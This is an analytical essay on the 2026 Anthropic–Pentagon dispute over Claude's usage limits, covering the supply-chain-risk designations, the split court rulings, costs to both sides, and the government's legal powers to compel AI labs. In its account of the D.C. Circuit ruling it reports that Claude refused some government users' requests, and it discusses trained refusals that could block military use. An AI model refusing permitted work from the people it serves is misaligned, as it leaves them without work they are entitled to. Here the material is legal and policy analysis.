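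Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, explained in 2021 why the older pattern might not repeat. The Pentagon is the only buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers, so it can dictate terms to the companies that make them. In Silicon Valley, she said, "they're not even an important minority buyer". The Pentagon therefore changed its contracting rules to attract technology companies, which is how the prototype agreements became popular.

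### What defense money does to research

Military money might still change what a lab works on, even if the lab doesn't depend on it. Economists have studied how defense research affects private research, though mainly how much of it is done. A 2025 paper by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* used data on industries in many developed countries and on individual French firms. Because governments may fund research in industries that are already booming, which would make a simple comparison misleading, the paper used changes in defense research spending. These often follow wars and political shifts rather than an industry's prospects.

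"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry. Dubach also cites the paper's estimate that private research spending in the United States is $85 billion higher than it would be without the government's defense spending. Public money therefore attracted private money instead of replacing it. If AI followed this pattern, military funding would also increase a lab's privately funded research, so the military's share of the lab's research would not necessarily grow.

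The result is hard to apply to a frontier lab, however, because it is an average over industries in which governments already paid for a good deal of research. A 10% increase in the Pentagon's known payments to OpenAI would be only a few hundred thousand dollars, which is very unlikely to raise the company's own research budget by 5%.

The paper also measures how much research companies do without tracking its subject. If a lab spent more in total but moved its best people from medicine to target recognition, the 5% to 6% figure would look the same. Dubach makes this objection, and suspects that Lockheed's research is now almost entirely on classified weapons that do little for civilian technology. Bell Labs did a lot of military work too, but a 1956 antitrust settlement made its parent company, AT&T, license its transistor patents free of charge, which helped start the civilian chip industry.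 Classified AI research would have no similar route to civilian use unless the government created one.

OpenAI withheld part of GPT-2 in 2019, closed GPT-3 in 2020 and kept GPT-4's design secret in 2023, all before it dropped its ban on military use. These dates don't support Dubach's view that the labs' growing secrecy is a sign that they are turning into defense contractors. Commercial rivalry and worries about misuse explain OpenAI's decisions well enough. Whether military work is steering a lab's research depends on how much of its staff and computing power that work takes up, which the published contracts don't show. A lab that gets 1% of its revenue from the Pentagon could be assigning far more than 1% of the staff with its scarcest skills to Pentagon work.

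## What Anthropic's refusal cost the company and the military

If the Pentagon pays the labs as little as the known contracts suggest, a leading lab should be able to survive losing that income. Anthropic lost it in 2026, and its case is the best available evidence of what a lab loses by insisting on limits, though not of what it would lose by refusing military work altogether.

### From classified supplier to supply chain risk

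The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were in force when the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when the Pentagon awarded the company up to $200 million in July 2025.

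The two limits still allowed many uses of Claude in war. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, but that such a use would not have violated either limit. Hours after the Pentagon acted against the company in February, he told CBS News that Anthropic had been the "most lean forward" of the AI companies in working with the government.

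The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December 4 until March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael traded draft wording by email. According to *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026), the emails, which came out through the court case, show that the two sides were arguing about guardrails rather than access. On January 9, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services, so any later concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to written policy.

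Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

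At 3:47 the next afternoon, with more than an hour left before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, along with a ban on "any commercial activity" between Anthropic and companies that do business with the military, which the president had not mentioned. As Hegseth was posting this, Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal, according to a source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. OpenAI signed its own classified agreement the same day.

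Anthropic received the formal designations, issued under two different statutes, on March 4. That morning Michael had sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued five days later. On March 26, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's commercial ban and one of the two designations. An appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force on April 8 and upheld it on September 25, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, so the Pentagon kept removing it during the litigation and had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October.

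### The price of refusing in public

Losing a contract over its terms is an ordinary business risk. Anthropic also received a national security designation and, for 27 days, faced a ban on dealing with any company that supplied the military. It matters which of its actions led to the designation and the ban.

Judge Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public. The two limits had been in place for two years, while officials praised Claude, and the government's records contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. The Washington appeals court, which ruled on the other designation, found that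 Hegseth had acted within his powers.

If Lin is right, Anthropic lost more than a lab would from refusing alone, and a lab that refuses quietly might lose little besides the contract. But refusing quietly may be hard. Journalists were citing unnamed sources on both sides' positions weeks before Amodei published his statement, and a lab whose employees care about military work can't count on them to keep a dispute private.

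### The military account

Anthropic's two-year Pentagon agreement would have paid at most $200 million, an average of $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the company's annual revenue.

The company had more to lose from contractors that used Claude in their work for the military. The managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures said in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that ten companies the firm backs had stopped using Claude for defense work and begun to replace it. These companies had large defense contracts and read the requirements strictly. The change was easier for a big contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin expected minimal impact.

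Anthropic also lost civilian customers because of the president's order. At least five agencies were using or testing Claude at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Judge Lin recounts that within about a week, the Treasury and the departments of State, Health, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security had cut off Anthropic's tools or started to. One partner, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though that work was unrelated to either of the two forbidden uses.

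Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%. By October, after about seven months, it had been almost entirely displaced from the Pentagon's own systems.

### Revenue, customers and investors

Anthropic's loss of business in the wider market is harder to measure. In March, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The company's lawyer gave a wider range, from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic to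 ask how the measures would affect them. But the revenue figures were forecasts by a company seeking emergency relief, which gave it a strong reason to stress the harm, and the larger forecasts assumed that the measures would stand.

Anthropic's revenue almost certainly grew between February and July, and probably by a lot. Todd put the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion in July. If Anthropic's had still been at its February level of $14 billion, OpenAI's would have been $86 billion, about six and a half times its revenue for all of 2025.

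Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't show that the refusal cost it nothing, because demand for AI was rising for everyone. The cost is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned without the dispute. If it would have reached $53 billion but the dispute held it to $50 billion, the $3 billion loss would equal 21% of its February revenue but less than 6% of the $53 billion. Its revenue would still have been 3.6 times as high as in February, so its sales figures alone would not reveal the loss.

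The usual way to estimate such a cost is to compare the company with a similar one that did not refuse. OpenAI is a poor control, though the obvious one, because the dispute changed its business too. It took on the classified work that Anthropic had refused on the terms offered, and some of its customers boycotted it. If some of those customers switched to Anthropic, the refusal brought in revenue as well as losing it, and it is uncertain whether Anthropic gained or lost overall.

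PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the administration, citing security concerns, forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model. Any sales it lost as a result would also reduce the annual total, further complicating the comparison. One can confidently say only that the refusal did not stop Anthropic from growing, though it may still have cost the company several billion dollars.

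Some of Anthropic's backers worried that the refusal would hurt the brand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business*. The company was valued at $380 billion and was widely expected to go public, possibly within the year. The Trump-linked firm 1789 Capital abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at just under $1 billion, that investment would have been about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's valuation.

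Hegseth's ban on commercial activity posed a much bigger danger. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) discloses that Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least 10% of the company. Both also supply the military. Read literally, the ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A lab can survive the loss of a $200 million contract, but it needs access to data centers to run a frontier model.

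The ban never did that much damage. Amodei argued that the law covered only work on specific Pentagon contracts, which somewhat reassured customers and investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic outside defense, Fortune reported. Then Lin suspended the ban. Anthropic's commercial results therefore show how a lab fares when it loses the military as a customer but a court blocks most of the other penalties. They are little evidence of how Anthropic would have fared if every Pentagon supplier had cut it off.

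### Standing at the technical frontier

Before the dispute, Anthropic's models were the best or close to it. Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model, according to Anthropic's brief. The company chose that quotation to help its case, but Hegseth's praise on February 24 supports the same conclusion, and he gave it while threatening the company.

Nine months later, Anthropic was still at the frontier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI compared Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, with OpenAI's, GPT-6.2 Astra. The two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On tasks from Epoch's own work, which it graded by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Anthropic and OpenAI also each found cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, which suggests that Anthropic's unreleased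 models had kept up as well.

This is good evidence that a lab can remain a leading one without accepting the military's terms, but it covers only one company and less than a year. Anthropic built the models it released in late 2026 partly with money, staff and computing it had secured before February, and a shortage of any of these could take more than nine months to show.

### Mythos and the rest of the government

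While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were asking for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, in talks the company called "productive and constructive." Judge Lin's account of the facts includes all of these events, and the government did not dispute them.

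The evidence that agencies actually used Mythos is weaker. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies that wanted to use it, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Lin cited these reports without finding that they were true. She noted, however, that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

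NASA's reported use is easy to explain. The agency had dropped at least some of its access to Anthropic's services after the president's order, but Lin suspended that order in March. The NSA's use is harder to explain because the agency is part of the Pentagon, which still had one designation in force. If the report is right, part of the department was adopting Anthropic's best model for security work while the rest was getting rid of Claude.

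The administration never agreed on how to treat Anthropic. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that the company and the president were "in tune", but Michael responded that it was still a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

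The Mythos talks are better evidence that states will draw in every leading lab than most of the Pentagon's contracts are. Officials had publicly disowned Anthropic and had several rivals to choose from, yet within weeks some of them wanted its technology. But Anthropic said it committed substantial resources at no cost to its national security customers, so it did not sell at least some of the help it gave.

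### Seven months to move the military

The first burden on the military was replacing Anthropic's products. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove them within 180 days, by September 1. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael gave his figure of 90% on September 10, after the deadline had passed. He told Vincent that Maven and the other Palantir work had moved "months ago", so the remaining systems must have been smaller or harder to move. The whole job overran by about a month.

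Michael said that soldiers on Maven who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok much faster than both. A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, and people building applications picked the model they wanted.

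Neither man is a neutral witness. Michael led the negotiations that failed and wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. Sankar told the same interviewer that customers' ability to switch models had been driving Palantir's commercial growth, so a painful switch would have been bad advertising. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from 4,000 hours of work to four. If that is roughly right, the military kept most of the gain after losing Claude, but Sankar gave no measurements to support his figure.

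What the soldiers told Michael also has a simpler explanation. Judge Lin explains that a model on a military network does not change after delivery, and that upgrading it means replacing it with a new one that has passed the government's tests. The Pentagon was removing Claude from March onwards, so it had little reason to approve new versions. The soldiers were probably comparing a version of ChatGPT from the summer with a version of Claude from the winter or earlier. AI models improve so quickly that the soldiers would likely prefer the newer one, whichever company had made it.

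There is little independent evidence on how the replacements compare with Claude. Claude did better on Epoch's hand-graded tasks, but those came from a research group's office work, and Epoch tested the public models rather than the versions on military networks. The official who worked twelve times faster at home with Claude than on government systems blamed the portal's missing connections, so the difference in speed doesn't show which model is better. Maven's user numbers kept rising through the changeover, which would be surprising if the replacements had been very bad. The Pentagon has published no accuracy or error figures from before or after the switch, and those would be the best evidence by far.

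Some of the cost fell on other companies. Trade associations representing government contractors told the court that some members had lost existing contracts, had partnerships frozen, or had to re-engineer products they sell to the government. The military may pay for part of this through higher prices. The associations also said their members feared the same treatment without warning, though eight companies signed classified-network agreements two months after the designation.

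An abrupt withdrawal during the war with Iran would have hurt the military much more than the six-month phase-out. The Pentagon would have had to test and install other models eventually anyway, since Michael didn't want to rely on a single model, but the dispute forced it to hurry.

### What a few months' lag is worth

The lasting cost to the military, if there is one, is that it may have to use weaker models than it could have had. One way to put a number on this is the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate holds, a model that is *m* months behind the leader has a horizon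 shorter by a factor of

2^(*m*/3.6).

METR estimated the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. The last column of the table starts from that figure.

| Months behind the leader | Horizon shorter by a factor of | Horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27 hours |
| 3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |

A lag of three or six months is realistic for a military that could get no closed frontier model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that the best model with freely downloadable weights, a Chinese one, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American one was about six months behind. Soldiers who choose Nemotron, an American open-weight model, are therefore probably at least six months behind. They might have good reasons to choose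 it, since a military can run such a model on its own machines without the maker's involvement.

But the Pentagon lost only one supplier of closed models. It kept OpenAI, Google and xAI, so its lag is the gap between Anthropic's best model and the best of theirs. By Epoch's benchmark index, that gap was roughly zero in November, but it will open whenever Anthropic pulls ahead, until a rival catches up. If Anthropic led by two months half the time, the military would spend that half using models with a horizon about a third shorter than Anthropic's. This loss is modest, but it would have been much larger if several labs had refused.

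This is only a rough guide to military value. METR's tasks are mostly software, and it counts a model as able to do a task that it fails half the time, a success rate that would be too low for choosing targets. A horizon that is 3.2 times shorter also does not make a model 3.2 times less useful. Condensing an intelligence report takes a person perhaps an hour, so a model with a horizon of 8.5 hours should handle it about as well as one with 27. The rest of the decision cycle also limits the benefit of better analysis, and the military's approval process may mean it gets models months after the public does, whichever labs it buys from.

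The lag would matter most in long, difficult work whose results a computer can check, such as finding flaws in software. That work closely resembles METR's tasks, and a rival state that finds a flaw first can exploit it. Anthropic was offering its Mythos model for cybersecurity, and within the Pentagon, the NSA reportedly adopted it.

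## What the law lets a government force a lab to do

When Hegseth met Amodei in February 2026, he made two threats with very different legal effects. Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk would punish it for refusing by taking away business, but the company could keep refusing, as it did. Using the Defense Production Act would compel it to serve, because executives who disobeyed an order could face prosecution. The government made the designation but never issued an order under the Act.

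A lab's right to decline is worth much less if the government can override it whenever it badly wants a model. The table lists the main federal powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Legal test | Could it make an unwilling lab supply a model? | Could it make the lab retrain one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | Purchasing rules, and no retaliation for speech | No | No |
| Excluding a supplier | A finding of supply chain risk under one of two statutes | No | No |
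| Setting conditions on federal purchases | Authority under purchasing law | Only if the lab wants the sale | Only if the lab wants the sale |
| Requiring priority for defense orders | The order promotes national defense and the lab can fill it | Probably, for a model it already sells | Doubtful |
| Seizure or nationalization | Authority from Congress, and fair compensation | Yes, by taking the model | The government could retrain it, but could not make the staff help |

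### Declining to buy

An agency that dislikes a lab's terms can buy from someone else. The Supreme Court recognised in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, and nobody disputed that freedom in Anthropic's case before Judge Lin.

The main constitutional limit is on the government's motive. Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer declined to answer yes or no, though Lin thought the answer was obviously yes.

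The Pentagon told Lin that ordinary purchasing decisions would not have been enough, because a contractor might still use Claude inside a product it sold to the military. That is a real gap, but Michael never mentioned it in his memorandum justifying the designation. She also noted that ordinary purchasing rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

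Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The legal-analysis site Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
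| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld it, 2-1, on September 25, 2026 |

To use § 3252, the secretary must consult purchasing officials and then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no "less intrusive measures" are reasonably available. The secretary must also explain this to Congress. The designation covered all of Anthropic's products that fell within the rules, not only Claude, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

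Even so, it was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. Another law firm, Wiley, lists the government's concessions in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Military contractors could still use Claude for their commercial work and for other federal agencies. Under the § 3252 designation, they could even use an ordinary Claude license to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid that separately.

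The 2018 law also lets the government bar a supplier across the whole government, but only through a separate order. Wiley noted in April that the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

### Lin's ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Congress had been worried about hidden sabotage, such as counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Openly insisting on contract terms is quite different from hidden sabotage.

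The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees that didn't discuss any milder measure. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He produced it one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion.

The government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. A week later, Michael wrote only about what the company might hide in future versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

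Lin found that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing before acting. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company, which the government admitted had no basis in the statute. This part of her ruling matters most for other labs, because a ban that cut a lab off from its data centers would come close to compulsion.

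### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains its reasoning in detail.

The case depended largely on the word "manipulate". The majority read it to cover anyone who shapes a product so that it will not do something the military wants. Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also noted that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

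Anthropic had no way to switch off a model already in use, but this did not reassure the majority. The judges wrote that the military needs new versions and cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Anthropic decides through training how each new version behaves. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because the Pentagon tests every new version and chooses when to install it. Her argument works well for ordinary tasks but is weaker for rare combat situations, since a test can miss a refusal that only an unusual request would trigger.

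Judge Karen Henderson dissented. "Manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the law's list of dangers, so she took it to mean something similarly deceptive, whereas Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

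Both readings have some support in the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to one item on the list but not to "manipulate", and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". These choices favour the majority. But widening the group of people who might pose a threat does not make an open refusal a threat. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

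The majority's reading applies very widely, because every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's safety stack, which can block a request while the military is using the model, seems to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic's contract terms. A secretary would not have to designate OpenAI, but could threaten to. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

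A lab could ignore the designation if it had never sold to the military and its customers did not build military products. The ruling therefore weakens labs that want to supply the Pentagon on their own terms much more than labs that want to stay out.

### How both orders can stand

Judge Lin set aside the designation under § 3252, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under § 4713. The government calls the two designations "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). Lin could not have overturned the second because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review designations under § 4713, the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252.

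In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's order prevents other agencies from carrying out the president's ban, but an agency may still drop Anthropic for ordinary reasons. The General Services Administration, which handles much civilian purchasing, restored access to Anthropic's models on April 3, after Lin's preliminary order.

The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The courts also disagree about whether the process was fair. The D.C. Circuit held that any failure to warn Anthropic was harmless, because the company got a chance to respond afterwards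 and Hegseth rejected its arguments in June.

Lin had the better evidence on motive, including Michael's complaint about the press and his email saying a deal was close. But the D.C. Circuit's explanation also fits the timing, since Anthropic's refusal and its public statement came on the same day. Officials may have had both motives, wanting to replace a supplier that refused their terms and to make an example of it.

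On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case because the circuit had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

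The government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal of her final order would also go to the Ninth Circuit. WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, expected years of appeals over both rulings.

### Conditions on every federal purchase

The government can also write its demands into purchasing rules, which lets it avoid a public fight with any one lab. Hegseth's January memorandum did this for Pentagon contracts by requiring an "any lawful use" clause. In March 2026 the GSA proposed a similar clause for AI sold to civilian agencies. Such a rule applies to every seller, so it is harder to challenge as retaliation against one lab.

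A contract clause about how the government may use what it buys still needs a basis in purchasing law. When President Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid, several appeals courts blocked the rule because they doubted that purchasing law authorized it. The clause would probably survive that objection because it is much closer to ordinary purchasing than a vaccine requirement is.

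The Constitution limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt its policy on prostitution as their own. By the same logic, an agency can probably insist that a model it buys for its own work come without usage restrictions. It would have much more trouble requiring a lab to drop those restrictions for all its customers, or to stop arguing for them in public.

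The government's purchasing conditions can affect how a lab trains its models as well as the terms of its contracts. A July 2025 executive order required agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. To make the sale, a lab might have to change its model or train a separate one for the government, but it could ignore the order if it didn't want the sale. Ignoring it would be harder if agencies also required their contractors to use only compliant models, because the lab would then lose some private customers too.

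### Bills and the White House Accord

Congress could change what "any lawful use" permits. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without human authorization. If a bill like this passed, the uses Anthropic objected to would become unlawful, so contracts with an "any lawful use" clause would exclude them. The lab would not need a contractual right to refuse those uses, and the Pentagon could not get around the ban by switching to another lab. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves such a bill's chances, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

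The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, binds them more loosely. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

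Those two promises concern how labs check their own models, and neither would require a lab to sell to the military. But the accord gives officials regular contact with the labs and a record of which ones cooperate. A lab that depends on the government for permits and export licenses may also hesitate to leave a voluntary accord that the president has signed.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting the government order a lab to work. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and to fill it ahead of other orders. The president only has to find that the company can perform the contract. Someone who willfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, and up to a year in prison, which would matter to its executives. The government can also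 ask a court to enforce the order.

Most of the act's provisions are temporary. In 2018 Congress extended them to September 30, 2025, so any order issued under them after that date depends on a later extension.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act on AI labs only to get information, which is a much smaller step than forcing them to supply a product. President Biden's 2023 order used it to require companies to report on the training of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

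The government would have its strongest case if it ordered a model the lab already sells. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the military for over a year, so it could hardly claim to be unable to supply it. Its two limits on military use were also purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. An order to supply the same version without the limits would therefore change the contract but not the software.

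The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a company reject one if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could make a decent argument that its two limits were among those terms, because it had applied them to military work from the start. The government would answer that a limit on military operations is nothing like a price or a payment date, and that the act exists to override a seller's preferences in an emergency. No court has decided this for an AI model. Judges' usual deference on national security would help the government, especially during a war.

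Retraining is a harder case. The same rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a version of Claude trained to help with autonomous weapons would arguably be a new item. The government could point to March 2020, when President Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which GM did not normally make. But GM was already preparing to build them with another company, so the case is weak evidence that the government can force an unwilling company to develop something new. A lab would also argue that the government was compelling its speech by dictating how its model answers.

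Even a successful order might not get the Pentagon what it wants. By the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the military needs new versions as they appear. A model delivered under an order for the current version would be outdated within months, while an order for all future models would require the lab's best researchers to do work they object to. A court can check that a company has delivered a file, but it would struggle to tell whether the researchers had tried their hardest. The Pentagon would also have to trust software from a supplier it had coerced.

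When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he made one other demand that looked like compulsion, threatening Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month phase-out. He cited no law requiring the company to help. Anthropic had already offered to help, so nobody had to establish whether such a law existed.

### Seizure and nationalization

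In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6-3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the Court found it in neither. Under Justice Robert Jackson's test, which has become the standard, a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

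A president who seized an AI lab without a new law would be in a position much like Truman's in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize the steel mills. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act still lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses. To use it against an AI lab, the government would have to persuade a court that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are articles or materials.

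*Youngstown* gives a lab less protection when the government stops buying from it. Anthropic relied on the case to argue that the president had no power to ban its products from every agency. Lin rejected that claim because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked that power. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the ban, but on other grounds.

Congress could nationalize a lab by passing a law, as it did with nuclear material in 1946. The Fifth Amendment would then require fair compensation, normally market value. At their valuations in early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together would have cost $1.22 trillion, more than Congress provided for the entire Pentagon that fiscal year. That price would not stop a frightened Congress, but it makes nationalization a poor way to settle a dispute over two contract terms.

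The government may have a much cheaper form of taking when the military already has a copy of the model. Under a federal law on copyright, an owner whose work the government uses without permission can sue for money but cannot get a court to stop the use. If that law covers model weights, which is unsettled, the Pentagon could break the license and pay damages. It could then use only the version it had, with whatever refusals the lab had trained into it.

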